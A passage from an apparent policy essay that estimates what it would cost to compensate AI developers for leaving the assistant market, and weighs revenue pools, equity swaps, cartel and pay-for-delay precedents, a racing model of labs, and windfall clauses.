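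| Consumer | $23 billion | $35 billion |
| Workplace | $33 billion | $77 billion |
| Broad | $118 billion | $138 billion |

The broad boundary covers everything the two firms sell, and its high case uses the $70 billion figure for OpenAI. The revenue at stake is four or five times what it is under the consumer boundary, mainly because the broad boundary includes coding and other business uses.

### Google, Meta and the advertising already built on people

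Google and Meta also have assistants with very large audiences, but neither reported its assistant's revenue separately in its 2025 results, so the consumer row is too low. Google may value its assistant highly even if it earns little from it directly, since people who ask a rival's chatbot may stop searching on Google.

Both companies do publish their advertising revenue. In 2025 Google took in about $295 billion from advertising and Meta about $196 billion. Most of this money comes from older products, such as search results and social feeds, so it falls outside the human-facing AI market as defined at the start. But the systems that choose the advertisements predict what people will click, so a rule against AI that relies on understanding people would cover them if read literally. The broad boundary would then include more than $600 billion of revenue instead of $118 billion.

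Even a narrower rule could cut into Meta's advertising business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2025 that advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $60 billion a year through tools in which AI runs the whole campaign. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to choose which advertisements to show them. Advertising based on the assistant and on social feeds now shares data, and Meta could relabel revenue from one as revenue from the other if only one qualified for compensation. Meta could also cite actual profits in a claim for compensation, which the AI companies mostly can't, because it made an operating profit of about $83 billion in 2025.

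### What technical-only AI earns

Sellers of technical AI earn far less. Drug design is the most developed part of the field. In January 2024 Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug discovery, announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to about $3 billion. The two drug companies paid only $82.5 million of that upfront. The rest depends on whether candidate drugs pass a series of milestones, and most candidates fail.

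Established sellers are also small. Schrödinger, which sells molecular simulation software and designs drugs with partners, had revenue of about $208 million in 2024. Recursion, which uses machine learning to search for drugs, had about $59 million. With Isomorphic's initial payments, the three total roughly $350 million. These figures are two years old and the field moves quickly, but ten times as much would still be only $3.5 billion, or 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in.

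Engineering software is a larger business. Ansys, whose programs simulate how physical designs behave, had revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2024, and Synopsys bought it for about $35 billion the following year. Synopsys and its rival Cadence sell chip-design software and had combined revenue of about $10.8 billion. All three firms now sell AI features, but customers pay mainly for conventional simulation and design programs. Counting all this revenue as technical-only AI would add about $13 billion, and a developer that left the assistant market would have to win that money from companies that have spent decades building their products.

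In materials science, most of the large published sums are investments. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025 to build AI that runs physical experiments. Companies have started to sell scientific AI services, but these often run on general language models. Edison Scientific launched an AI research system called Kosmos in late 2025 at $200 a run. Kosmos reads papers and writes reports, so it would probably fail a strict test for technical-only AI.

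Sales of these tools understate their value to society, because a drug company keeps most of the gain from a successful drug and may not see it for a decade. That extra value does little to help a developer that needs to replace its income next year.

### Why revenue, profit and valuation give different bills

Revenue overstates the payment a developer needs, because forgone profit is net of costs. Current profit is also a poor guide. Judged by it alone, OpenAI would gain by closing down and a payer would owe it nothing, which is absurd. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. That loss excludes another $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report on the same results.

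Anthropic is close to breaking even. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that without pay in shares and a charitable programme it would have kept 15% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $10 billion a year. (Anthropic's much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months came mostly from an accounting charge, which arose because the notes it must convert into shares had become more valuable.)

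Neither company's profit shows what it would lose by leaving, because it would still have to pay some of its costs. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than its current annual revenue. If Anthropic gave up all its sales and could neither cancel these contracts nor find another use for the computers, it would need about $70 billion in the first year to pay its suppliers.

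A developer that left the market could try to rent its computers to somebody else. In the third quarter Anthropic paid much more for computing at short notice than under its long contracts, so a firm that left alone might sublet at a profit. But if every large developer left together, they would all have computers to rent out and few customers would want them. An industry-wide agreement could therefore cost more per firm than a deal with a single firm.

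Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic on the growth they expect. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. At a discount rate of 10%, with profits growing by 5% a year, a company is worth 20 times its annual profit. On those terms, the two firms would need combined profits of about $137 billion a year to be worth $2.75 trillion. Even if they kept 30% of revenue as profit, they would need about $460 billion of revenue a year, nearly four times their current revenue.

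Investors have some grounds for expecting this. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, although its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI has barely begun to earn money from people who don't pay for ChatGPT, which had more than a billion weekly users in August, according to Blake. Its advertising brings in about $1 a year for each of them. Meta earns about $55 for each person who uses its products on a given day. If OpenAI could match that for every weekly user, which is a generous assumption, advertising alone would bring in more than its total revenue today. A firm asked to give up consumer chat would want payment for some of that potential revenue, even though it may never earn it.

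### An annual payment and a one-off buyout

A payer could set the annual payment by multiplying the firms' current revenue by the profit margin they might have as mature businesses. The table below uses a margin of 20% in the low case, close to the 19% adjusted margin of Anthropic's best quarter, and 40% in the high case, about the same as Meta's.

A buyout pays for all future profits at once. The low case values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, and the high case uses $1.4 trillion and $2 trillion. The calculation splits each firm's value between its products in proportion to their revenue. The last column converts the buyout into a fixed yearly payment that lasts forever, at a discount rate of 10%.

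| Boundary | Annual payment based on today's revenue | One-off buyout | Fixed annual payment worth as much as the buyout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $5–14 billion | $0.57–1.0 trillion | $57–100 billion |
| Workplace | $7–31 billion | $0.76–2.2 trillion | $76–220 billion |
| Broad | $24–55 billion | $2.55–3.4 trillion | $255–340 billion |

The estimates for the consumer boundary run from $5 billion to $100 billion a year, and nearly all of that spread comes from how much future growth the payer has to cover. The payer's choice of method matters more than its choice of boundary. A payment that rose by 5% a year could start at half the amount in the last column but would overtake the fixed payment after about 15 years.

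At the broad boundary, the fixed annual payment is more than twice the two firms' current revenue. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero would cover even the lowest figure in the table for only a few weeks.

Company valuations are an unreliable basis for a bill this large. Anthropic's shares rose as high as $114.99 on their first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The rise from the offer price added almost $600 billion to its value, slightly more than the cheapest buyout in the table. By the close, the price had fallen to just over $97, Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

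That closing price should have meant a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. Yet *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion, which is lower than the valuation at the offer price. The two valuations must use different share counts, about 18 billion and 13 billion. The smaller count presumably leaves out shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet hold. Those people would expect compensation too, so $1.3 trillion is probably too low even for the low case.

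Other adjustments would reduce the bill. The firms would keep their cash, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before it raised about $81 billion from the share sale. They would also keep the prospect of using AI for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as AI that improves its own successors. If investors are paying partly for that, dividing the valuation by current sales charges the payer for something the firm might not have to give up. (A technical-only rule might or might not allow it, and a safety-minded payer would hardly want to encourage it.)

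Anthropic's directors might also accept less than the full market price. The company is a public benefit corporation, so they must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of other people it affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust with no financial stake can generally choose most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. A payer would therefore need to convince the founders and the trust more than public stockholders. Most other sellers have no such arrangement.

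The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and it omits the extra payment needed to deter cheating, which can push the total above the whole industry's profit. For any given market boundary, getting every seller to leave would probably cost more than these figures, unless the firms would accept less because they fear a disaster themselves or are threatened with a ban.

### What users would lose

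Free chatbots have value to their users that doesn't appear in any company's revenue. Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it *consumer surplus*. A common way to estimate it is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up the product for a while.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) applied this method to generative AI in the United States. They found that users would want $98 on average to give it up for a month. Across about 82 million adult users, this comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, many times what the main sellers earned from it that year.

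The worldwide figure is much harder to estimate. Most of ChatGPT's billion weekly users live outside the United States, many on much lower incomes, and many use it only lightly. If the billion users would want an average of $5 a month to go without it, their loss would be $60 billion a year. At $20 a month, it would be $240 billion. Either amount is far more than the $20 billion to $25 billion OpenAI earns from consumers, and even $60 billion is more than the largest annual payment estimated from today's revenue for the consumer boundary. Including workplace assistants would increase the loss, since an employer who pays $75 a month per employee presumably expects more than $75 of work in return.

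A public payer should care about this loss more than its budget suggests. The payment moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, who may well spend or invest it, but nobody receives the benefits that users lose. Voters would also be paying to lose a popular product. Under the earlier budget condition, a government that values the added safety at $100 billion a year and expects its citizens to lose $60 billion of benefits should be willing to pay the developers at most $40 billion.

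These surveys may overstate the loss. Some users would switch to search engines or to an outsider's assistant, although each person who switched to an outsider would reduce the safety that the payment had bought. People may also use a product partly because everyone around them does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students about leaving social media for four weeks. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave together. Chatbots don't depend on friends being there in the same way, so the result may not carry over. It is more likely to apply to students or job applicants who use an assistant to keep up with competitors than to someone who asks one about a rash.

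## Pooling revenue or equity among developers

Voters may refuse to spend tens of billions of dollars a year to remove a product they like. Under revenue pooling, developers would pay one another instead.

### How a pool would work

Suppose three developers have left the assistant market and now earn 12, 6 and 3 a year from technical work. These figures use the same units as the earlier three-firm example, where each would earn 20 a year by selling assistants in open competition. Each developer pays half its technical profit into the pool, which collects 10.5 and pays each member 3.5. They end the year with 9.5, 6.5 and 5.

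Members first have to agree on what to contribute. Revenue is the easiest to audit, but a firm with thin margins could owe the pool more than its profit. Basing contributions on profit avoids that problem, but a firm can lower its reported profit by, for example, overpaying an affiliate for computing. Members could also contribute in kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared computing for safety work as one way labs could collaborate.

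Dividing the fund equally is simple, but it weakens the incentive to do technical work. With three members and half of profits pooled, a firm keeps only two thirds of each extra dollar of profit it earns. If they pool everything, it keeps one third. Equal shares also don't reflect how much each firm gave up. Members could divide the fund in proportion to their past assistant sales, but any firm that saw the agreement coming would try to inflate its sales beforehand.

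Auditors would need to check that members report their technical income honestly and that none have gone back to selling assistants. They could compare each firm's accounts with records held by others, such as the cloud companies that resell its models. They would find it harder to check how business customers use the models they rent.

Expelling a firm for cheating only hurts it if it takes more out of the pool than it puts in. The firm earning 12 pays in 6 and gets back 3.5, so expulsion would leave it 2.5 better off. Even the smallest firm would lose only 2 a year, and it could earn 50 as the only seller of assistants. The pool therefore needs a stronger penalty. Members could post bonds or agree that anyone who returns to the assistant market must share its profits there as well.

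### Swapping shares

Members could exchange shares instead of sending money to a fund every year. If three equally valuable firms each gave a third of their shares to each of the others, each would own a third of all three. A firm that lost customers to another would still get part of the profit from them as a shareholder. The shareholdings would also become more valuable as the firms grew, while a fixed yearly payment would stay the same.

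In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) suggested something similar for the company leading the race to build powerful AI. The leader would make deals with its competitors, including mergers, and competitors that held shares in the leader would have a reason to cooperate. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) makes a related case for opening AI companies to investors worldwide, including those in rival countries. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) Bostrom thinks rivals who can invest may be a little less willing to race. He also argues that established property rights may be more reliable than new institutions designed for AGI.

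That argument favours swaps over promises to share future profits. A lab that won the race would have a strong incentive to break such a promise, and perhaps the power to do so. If it had already handed over shares, it would have to take them back from their owners.

Small stakes probably do little to reduce competition. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights, and Google went on competing with it. Some evidence from airlines suggests that overlapping ownership can soften competition. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that large investors' holdings in several airlines had raised ticket prices by 3% to 7%, but Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the data and found no such effect. Those investors held minority stakes and didn't run the airlines, so a deliberate equity swap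 between developers might have a larger effect, especially if it included voting rights.

A full merger would end competition between its members. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. One was to merge the main labs, according to a Chinese account of the meeting, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). Altman preferred an international regulator. He also told staff that OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree.

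### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed, for no payment, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It said it would work out the details case by case, and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

People often call this the assist clause. OpenAI would help the other project but receive no stated share of its profits, so the arrangement is not quite a pool. The clause also leaves OpenAI a great deal of discretion. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the Charter has no measurable test of whether a project is safety-conscious or close to AGI.

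OpenAI does not appear to have formally withdrawn the promise, but its recent statements give little reason to rely on it. The Charter was still on the company's website in late June 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published new principles that omitted the promise. In that document, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't offer to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly beyond the documents, because the new principles don't mention the Charter's promise and so don't revoke it. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative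 to people, while praising competition for driving progress and giving people choice.

The clause is also much narrower than a commitment to leave the assistant market. It would apply once, near the end of a race, and OpenAI could sell assistants until then. If OpenAI stepped aside, the remaining labs would still race one another unless only one was left.

### Why labs race in Gan's model

Gan's model of three racing labs makes it possible to estimate how much a pool would slow such a race. It covers a period of fast progress that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* labs chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab's payoff is

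*U*<sub>n</sub> = exp(−*H*) × exp(−*rT*<sub>n</sub>) × (Π*p*<sub>n</sub> + *B*)

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where *H* is the danger accumulated across all the labs. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everyone's payoff. The second factor discounts the payoff at a monthly rate *r* over the *T*<sub>n</sub> months the lab takes to finish. In the brackets, *B* is the value of the business each lab will have in any case, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and *p*<sub>n</sub> is the lab's chance of winning it.

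Gan sets the chance of winning with a *logit contest*:

*p*<sub>n</sub> = exp(−*κT*<sub>n</sub>) / Σ exp(−*κT*<sub>m</sub>)

The sum runs over all the labs, and *κ* measures how much finishing early raises a lab's chance of winning the prize. If *κ* is zero, every lab has the same chance, and if it is very large, the first lab to finish almost always wins. Gan uses 0.075 a month, which gives a lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals a 55% chance of winning.

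A lab that finishes a month earlier gains in two ways. It avoids a month of discounting, worth *r*, and it improves its odds of winning, worth *κ*(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*). The lab also adds to the danger, but it counts only its own share of that. Let *V* be the reduction in accumulated danger from one more month of delay. The lab counts *V*/*N*, so it stops speeding up when *V*/*N* equals the two gains added together. Multiplying through by *N* gives what Gan calls the *racing hurdle*:

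*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)π

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by enough. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the required reduction would be only the discount rate, 0.25%. The prize would no longer matter because some lab would win it at any speed.

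Most of the racing hurdle comes from the contest, but that is partly because of how Gan set up the model. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses the value of *κ* that makes them do so. The assumptions that a race at this speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as an illustration. But the model does show that discounting and shared danger can't explain such a fast race on their own, because the labs spend just 0.33% of their computing power on research if *κ* is zero.

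The contest's effect depends on the assumptions. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but only 39% if each lab already counts all the danger it creates. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%. If the risk is below about 12%, or the race is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes the labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. Gan also holds each lab's research share constant throughout the race, fixes its safety spending and lets its computing power grow at the same rate whatever it does, whereas real labs would watch one another and adjust.

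The model also shows why a single lab has little reason to slow down. If one lab cuts its research to the pace of a common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. By Gan's formulas, the lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

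### Adding a pool to the model

A pool could insure a slower lab against that loss. Gan does not model pooling, so what follows is an extension of the model. Suppose the labs agree in advance that whoever wins will put a fraction *s* of the prize into a pool, to be divided equally. Each lab is then sure of *s*Π/*N*, and only (1 − *s*)Π still depends on winning. The labs are playing Gan's game with a smaller prize and a larger guaranteed business. The industry's total value hasn't changed, so the prize's share of it falls from π to (1 − *s*)π, and the hurdle becomes

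*V* = *Nr* + (1 − *s*)*κ*(*N* − 1)π

Pooling half the prize lowers the hurdle from 8.3% to 4.5% a month. Gan gets the same hurdle by making the contest half as decisive. Gan also solves the model for a prize worth a quarter of the industry's value, which is mathematically the same game as pooling half the prize. In that case, the labs spend about 8% of their computing power on research. If they pool the whole prize, winning no longer matters and the game is the same as Gan's version without a contest.

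Equity swaps go further. If each lab owns an equal share of every lab, it takes into account the damage a catastrophe would do to the whole industry and gets only a fraction of the benefit from finishing its own work sooner. The hurdle falls to *r*, the same as under a common rule. Gan finds that labs would also slow to this pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead.

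| Arrangement among three labs | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on research | Length of race, months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Half the prize pooled | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Whole prize pooled | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Complete equity swap | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The last row is less certain than the others because it depends on the assumption that a lab that gains nothing from a small change in speed would also gain nothing from a large one. In the version of the model where racing carries a 25% risk, pooling the whole prize would reduce the risk to about 10%.

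These results assume that every lab joins. If only two of the three pool the whole prize, each has about a quarter as much to gain as before, because it would have to give half of any winnings to its partner, and half of any improvement in its odds would come at its partner's expense. Starting from equal speeds, each member's hurdle falls to about 2.6% a month. The outsider's hurdle is still 8.3%, so it becomes much more likely to win as the members slow down, and it would not have to share the prize with them.

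The model concerns the speed of research and leaves out income from customers, so it can't show whether a pool would persuade a developer to stop selling assistants.

### What an empty pool can do

When nobody sells assistants, the pool contains only what members earn from technical work. Even the generous estimate of technical AI sales, $3.5 billion a year, is less than $5 billion, the lowest annual payment for leaving just the consumer market. Makers of chip-design and simulation software earn more, but they have no assistants to give up and no obvious reason to share their income.

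Even a richer pool couldn't compensate everyone, because a pool only moves money between members. Suppose a member would earn *f* from assistants and receives *z* from the pool, net of its own contribution. It is at least as well off as before only if *z* ≥ *f*. Across all members, the *z*s add up to zero, while the *f*s add up to the industry's entire profit from assistants. So members can't all be as well off as before unless they value restraint in itself or an outsider adds money.

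If developers fear a disaster, though, a pool may be able to share out the benefit of avoiding one. Suppose three firms would each give up 20 a year by leaving the market. One expects restraint to spare it losses of 40, and the other two expect it to spare them losses of 12 each. Those two need 8 each to be willing to leave, so the first can pay them 16 in total and still be 4 better off. But each firm has a reason to play down its fears, as in negotiations with an outside payer.

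An agreement to pool profits can deter cheating even if no money ever changes hands. In the earlier two-developer example, each developer earned 4 if both abstained and 2 if both sold assistants. If only one sold, it earned 6 and the other earned 0. Suppose they agree to split a fraction *s* of any assistant profits equally. A lone seller would then give the other developer 3*s* and keep 6 − 3*s*. If *s* is more than two thirds, the seller keeps less than the 4 it would earn by abstaining. A developer whose rival sells also does better by abstaining, because it receives 3*s*, which is more than the 2 it would earn by selling too. Both developers therefore abstain, and there are no assistant profits to share.

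Pooling works here because the example assumes that when one developer sells, each of them suffers a harm of 4. If the harm is only 1, and they share all assistant profits equally, each gets 6 when one of them sells and 4 when neither does, so they would do better to choose a seller and split the proceeds. Pooling stops developers from competing, but when most of the harm falls on the public, it gives them a common interest in selling.

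A narrower agreement would leave more revenue to share. If OpenAI and Anthropic gave up only their consumer products, they would still take in at least $83 billion a year from businesses. OpenAI would lose much more than Anthropic, so Anthropic would presumably have to compensate it. But Anthropic has few consumer sales, so it might reasonably question what it would gain by paying a competitor to leave that market.

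### Cartels that compensated their members

Some price-fixing cartels have used payments like these with considerable success. In the 1990s the producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, gave each member a sales quota and agreed that a firm that exceeded its quota would buy from firms that had fallen short. Makers of citric acid and several vitamins had similar arrangements.

Suppose the cartel price is 3, each unit costs 2 to make, and a firm sells 10 units more than its quota, for an extra profit of 10. It must then buy 10 units at 3 each from a firm that sold less than its quota, when it could have made them for 2. This cancels the extra profit, so the firm has no reason to take the other firm's customers. The purchase also looks like ordinary trade between two manufacturers.

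In *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (2007), Harrington and Skrzypacz explain why cartel members would pay one another. In their model, firms can see one another's sales but not their prices. Payments from firms that exceed their sales quotas to firms that fall short can sustain the cartel, while a price war that punishes all members equally can't. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), they consider firms that must rely on one another's sales reports. Each firm is tempted to underreport its sales so that it owes less, but it may report honestly if low total reported sales make the cartel more likely to break up.

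Some cartels hired outsiders to check the figures. In the 1990s AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, collected sales data from makers of organic peroxides, which are used in plastics, and worked out how far each had deviated from its quota.

Compensation seems to have helped cartels last. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a study of international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that cartels with a compensation scheme were less likely to collapse on their own, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. The cartels that adopted compensation may already have been better organised, so the scheme may not fully explain why they lasted. Cartels can also end through exposure, as the lysine cartel did after an executive secretly recorded its meetings for the FBI.

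A restraint agreement is like a cartel in which every quota is zero. A developer that sold assistants would owe all its profit to the developers that hadn't. In the three-firm example, a lone seller that earned 50 would keep none of it, whereas it would keep 16.7 if all three firms split the money equally. If the agreement were lawful, its members could also go to court to collect the debt, which cartel members cannot do.

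But the comparison is less encouraging in other ways. Cartel members paid their debts because losing the cartel's high prices would have cost them more. Developers that had left the assistant market would have no such profits to lose. The cartels also sold bulk chemicals, whose tonnage is much easier to measure than the share of a general AI service that counts as an assistant. They had trouble with outsiders too, and the vitamin C arrangement collapsed in 1995 as Chinese producers that had never joined took its customers.

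### Drug makers that paid rivals to wait

Drug companies have paid competitors to stay out of a market entirely, which is closer to what a restraint agreement requires. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug can challenge the patent on the original. The patent holder usually sues, and has sometimes settled by paying the challenger to delay selling the generic, which critics call *pay-for-delay*.

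The best-known case concerns AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. In 2006 Actavis, then called Watson, agreed to keep its generic version off the market until August 2015, more than five years before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. Two other companies were to receive totals of $60 million and $12 million. The companies said the payments were for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said the services were worth little and the real purpose of the payments was delay.

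Solvay could easily afford this. It had forecast that generic competition would cut its profits by $125 million a year, and the payments probably came to about a third of that or less. The money came from patients and insurers, who went on paying the full price. In 2010 the FTC estimated that pay-for-delay deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. It also found that settlements with a payment delayed generics about 17 months longer, on average, than settlements without one.

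So it is possible to pay capable firms to stay out of a profitable market for years, and for much less than the market is worth. But Solvay was still selling the drug, and its monopoly profit funded the payments. If every AI developer leaves the human-facing market, none of them earns a monopoly profit that could pay the others to stay out.

An agreement could let one developer keep selling assistants, under close supervision, and have it pay the others to stay out. Whether it could afford to depends on how much competition reduces profits. A generic drug is nearly identical to the original and sells for far less, so its arrival destroys most of the profit in the market. Assistants differ more from one another, so competition probably reduces their profits less. In the three-firm example, a lone seller earns 50, while three competing firms earn 60 between them. After paying each of the other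 two firms the 20 it could have earned, the seller would have 10 left, half of what it would earn in competition. This arrangement would also leave an assistant on the market, and much of the danger would remain if the first seller creates most of the risk.

Drug companies also had fewer potential entrants to pay. American law can give the first company to challenge a patent 180 days as the only generic competitor, so later challengers have less to gain. The law gives developers of assistants no such head start, and a pool that paid one newcomer to stay out would attract other newcomers.

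In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that payments for delay can violate antitrust law even when the patent would have covered the whole period. Settlements that the FTC considered potential pay-for-delay deals fell from 40 in fiscal year 2012 to 14 in fiscal year 2015. Developers that paid one another to leave the assistant market could face the same objection, and they would have no patent to cite in their defense. Felstead argues that even OpenAI's assist clause might count as an illegal agreement to restrict output if OpenAI carried it out. The American law that protects joint research excludes such agreements.

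## Windfall clauses and public equity funds

Developers that pay one another to leave a market may face an antitrust case. They could largely avoid this by promising the money to the public instead. Signing such a promise would also cost them very little if it covered only profits they will probably never earn.

### From a principle to a formula

The idea goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which proposed a "common good principle" under which people should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could follow this principle by promising to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year with everyone. Bostrom thought this promise would cost a company almost nothing to make, since any given firm is very unlikely to earn that much.

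*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a promise might work. A firm would owe money on its yearly pre-tax profit at rates set by bracket, as with income tax. The bracket thresholds are shares of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, so they rise as the economy grows.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket the firm owes |
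|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| 10–100% | 50% |

A firm whose profit equalled 2% of gross world product would owe about a tenth of that profit. Because each rate applies only to profit within its bracket, a firm always keeps more by earning more. The 1% rate is partly meant to get firms used to paying, since a firm that has made small payments for years will find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect a final version to differ.

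The windfall clause proposal leaves open who should receive the money. It would go to organisations that spend it to benefit people around the world, perhaps with special attention to workers who lose their jobs to AI. One option sketched in the proposal resembles a basic income, although it notes that some health programmes seem to do more good per dollar than cash does.

### What signing would cost

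To estimate the cost of a windfall clause, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from AI from 2060 onwards, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. The firm would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, all those payments are worth $649 million today, in 2010 dollars. This calculation reduces each year's value by 10%; the more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. They compare the $649 million with the roughly $414 million that the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. The clause is cheaper than the comparison suggests, because Gilead's figure covers one year of donations while the $649 million covers all future payments.

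O'Keefe and colleagues also base their legal argument on the low expected cost. The argument mainly concerns Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there must act in the company's interests, but judges usually defer to their business decisions, including reasonable gifts to charity. To judge what is reasonable, Delaware courts have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, which is 10% of a company's taxable income. A firm with windfall profits might owe more than that, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider only what the promise was expected to cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, but that doesn't make the original grant improper.

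This argument gets weaker as windfall profits become more likely. Anthropic's directors would find it harder to call such profits remote now that investors value the company at $1.5 trillion, although its status as a public benefit corporation gives them more freedom. Legal work on other countries has stalled. *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause*, a series on common-law countries outside the United States, was shelved by its author in 2023.

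### Whether today's firms would owe anything

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. A signatory would therefore start to pay once its profit passed $120 billion, and would reach the 20% rate at $1.2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $118 billion a year, so they would owe nothing even if they merged and had no costs.

| Firm | Yearly pre-tax profit | Share of gross world product | Owed each year |
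|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its adjusted third-quarter margin | $10 billion | 0.008% | nothing |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2025 | about $160 billion | 0.13% | $0.4 billion |
| A firm just reaching the 20% rate | $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| A firm twice that size | $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion |

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm above the first threshold, and Apple's profit was about 0.06% of gross world product. Alphabet has since crossed the threshold, but it would owe only 0.25% of its profit.

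The clause would therefore do almost nothing to discourage a developer from selling assistants. A firm that could earn $20 billion or even $50 billion a year from them would keep all of it, or 99% if it already had a business as large as Alphabet's.

### How large a pledge would change behaviour

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a much larger pledge. It extends Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's (2016) model of an AI race, in which each firm has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's level of safety. A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. Here *e* measures how much a firm minds losing.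 At *e* = 0.5, losing is half as bad as a disaster.

If the firms know one another's capabilities, the leader takes as much care as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*. For example, if *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster.

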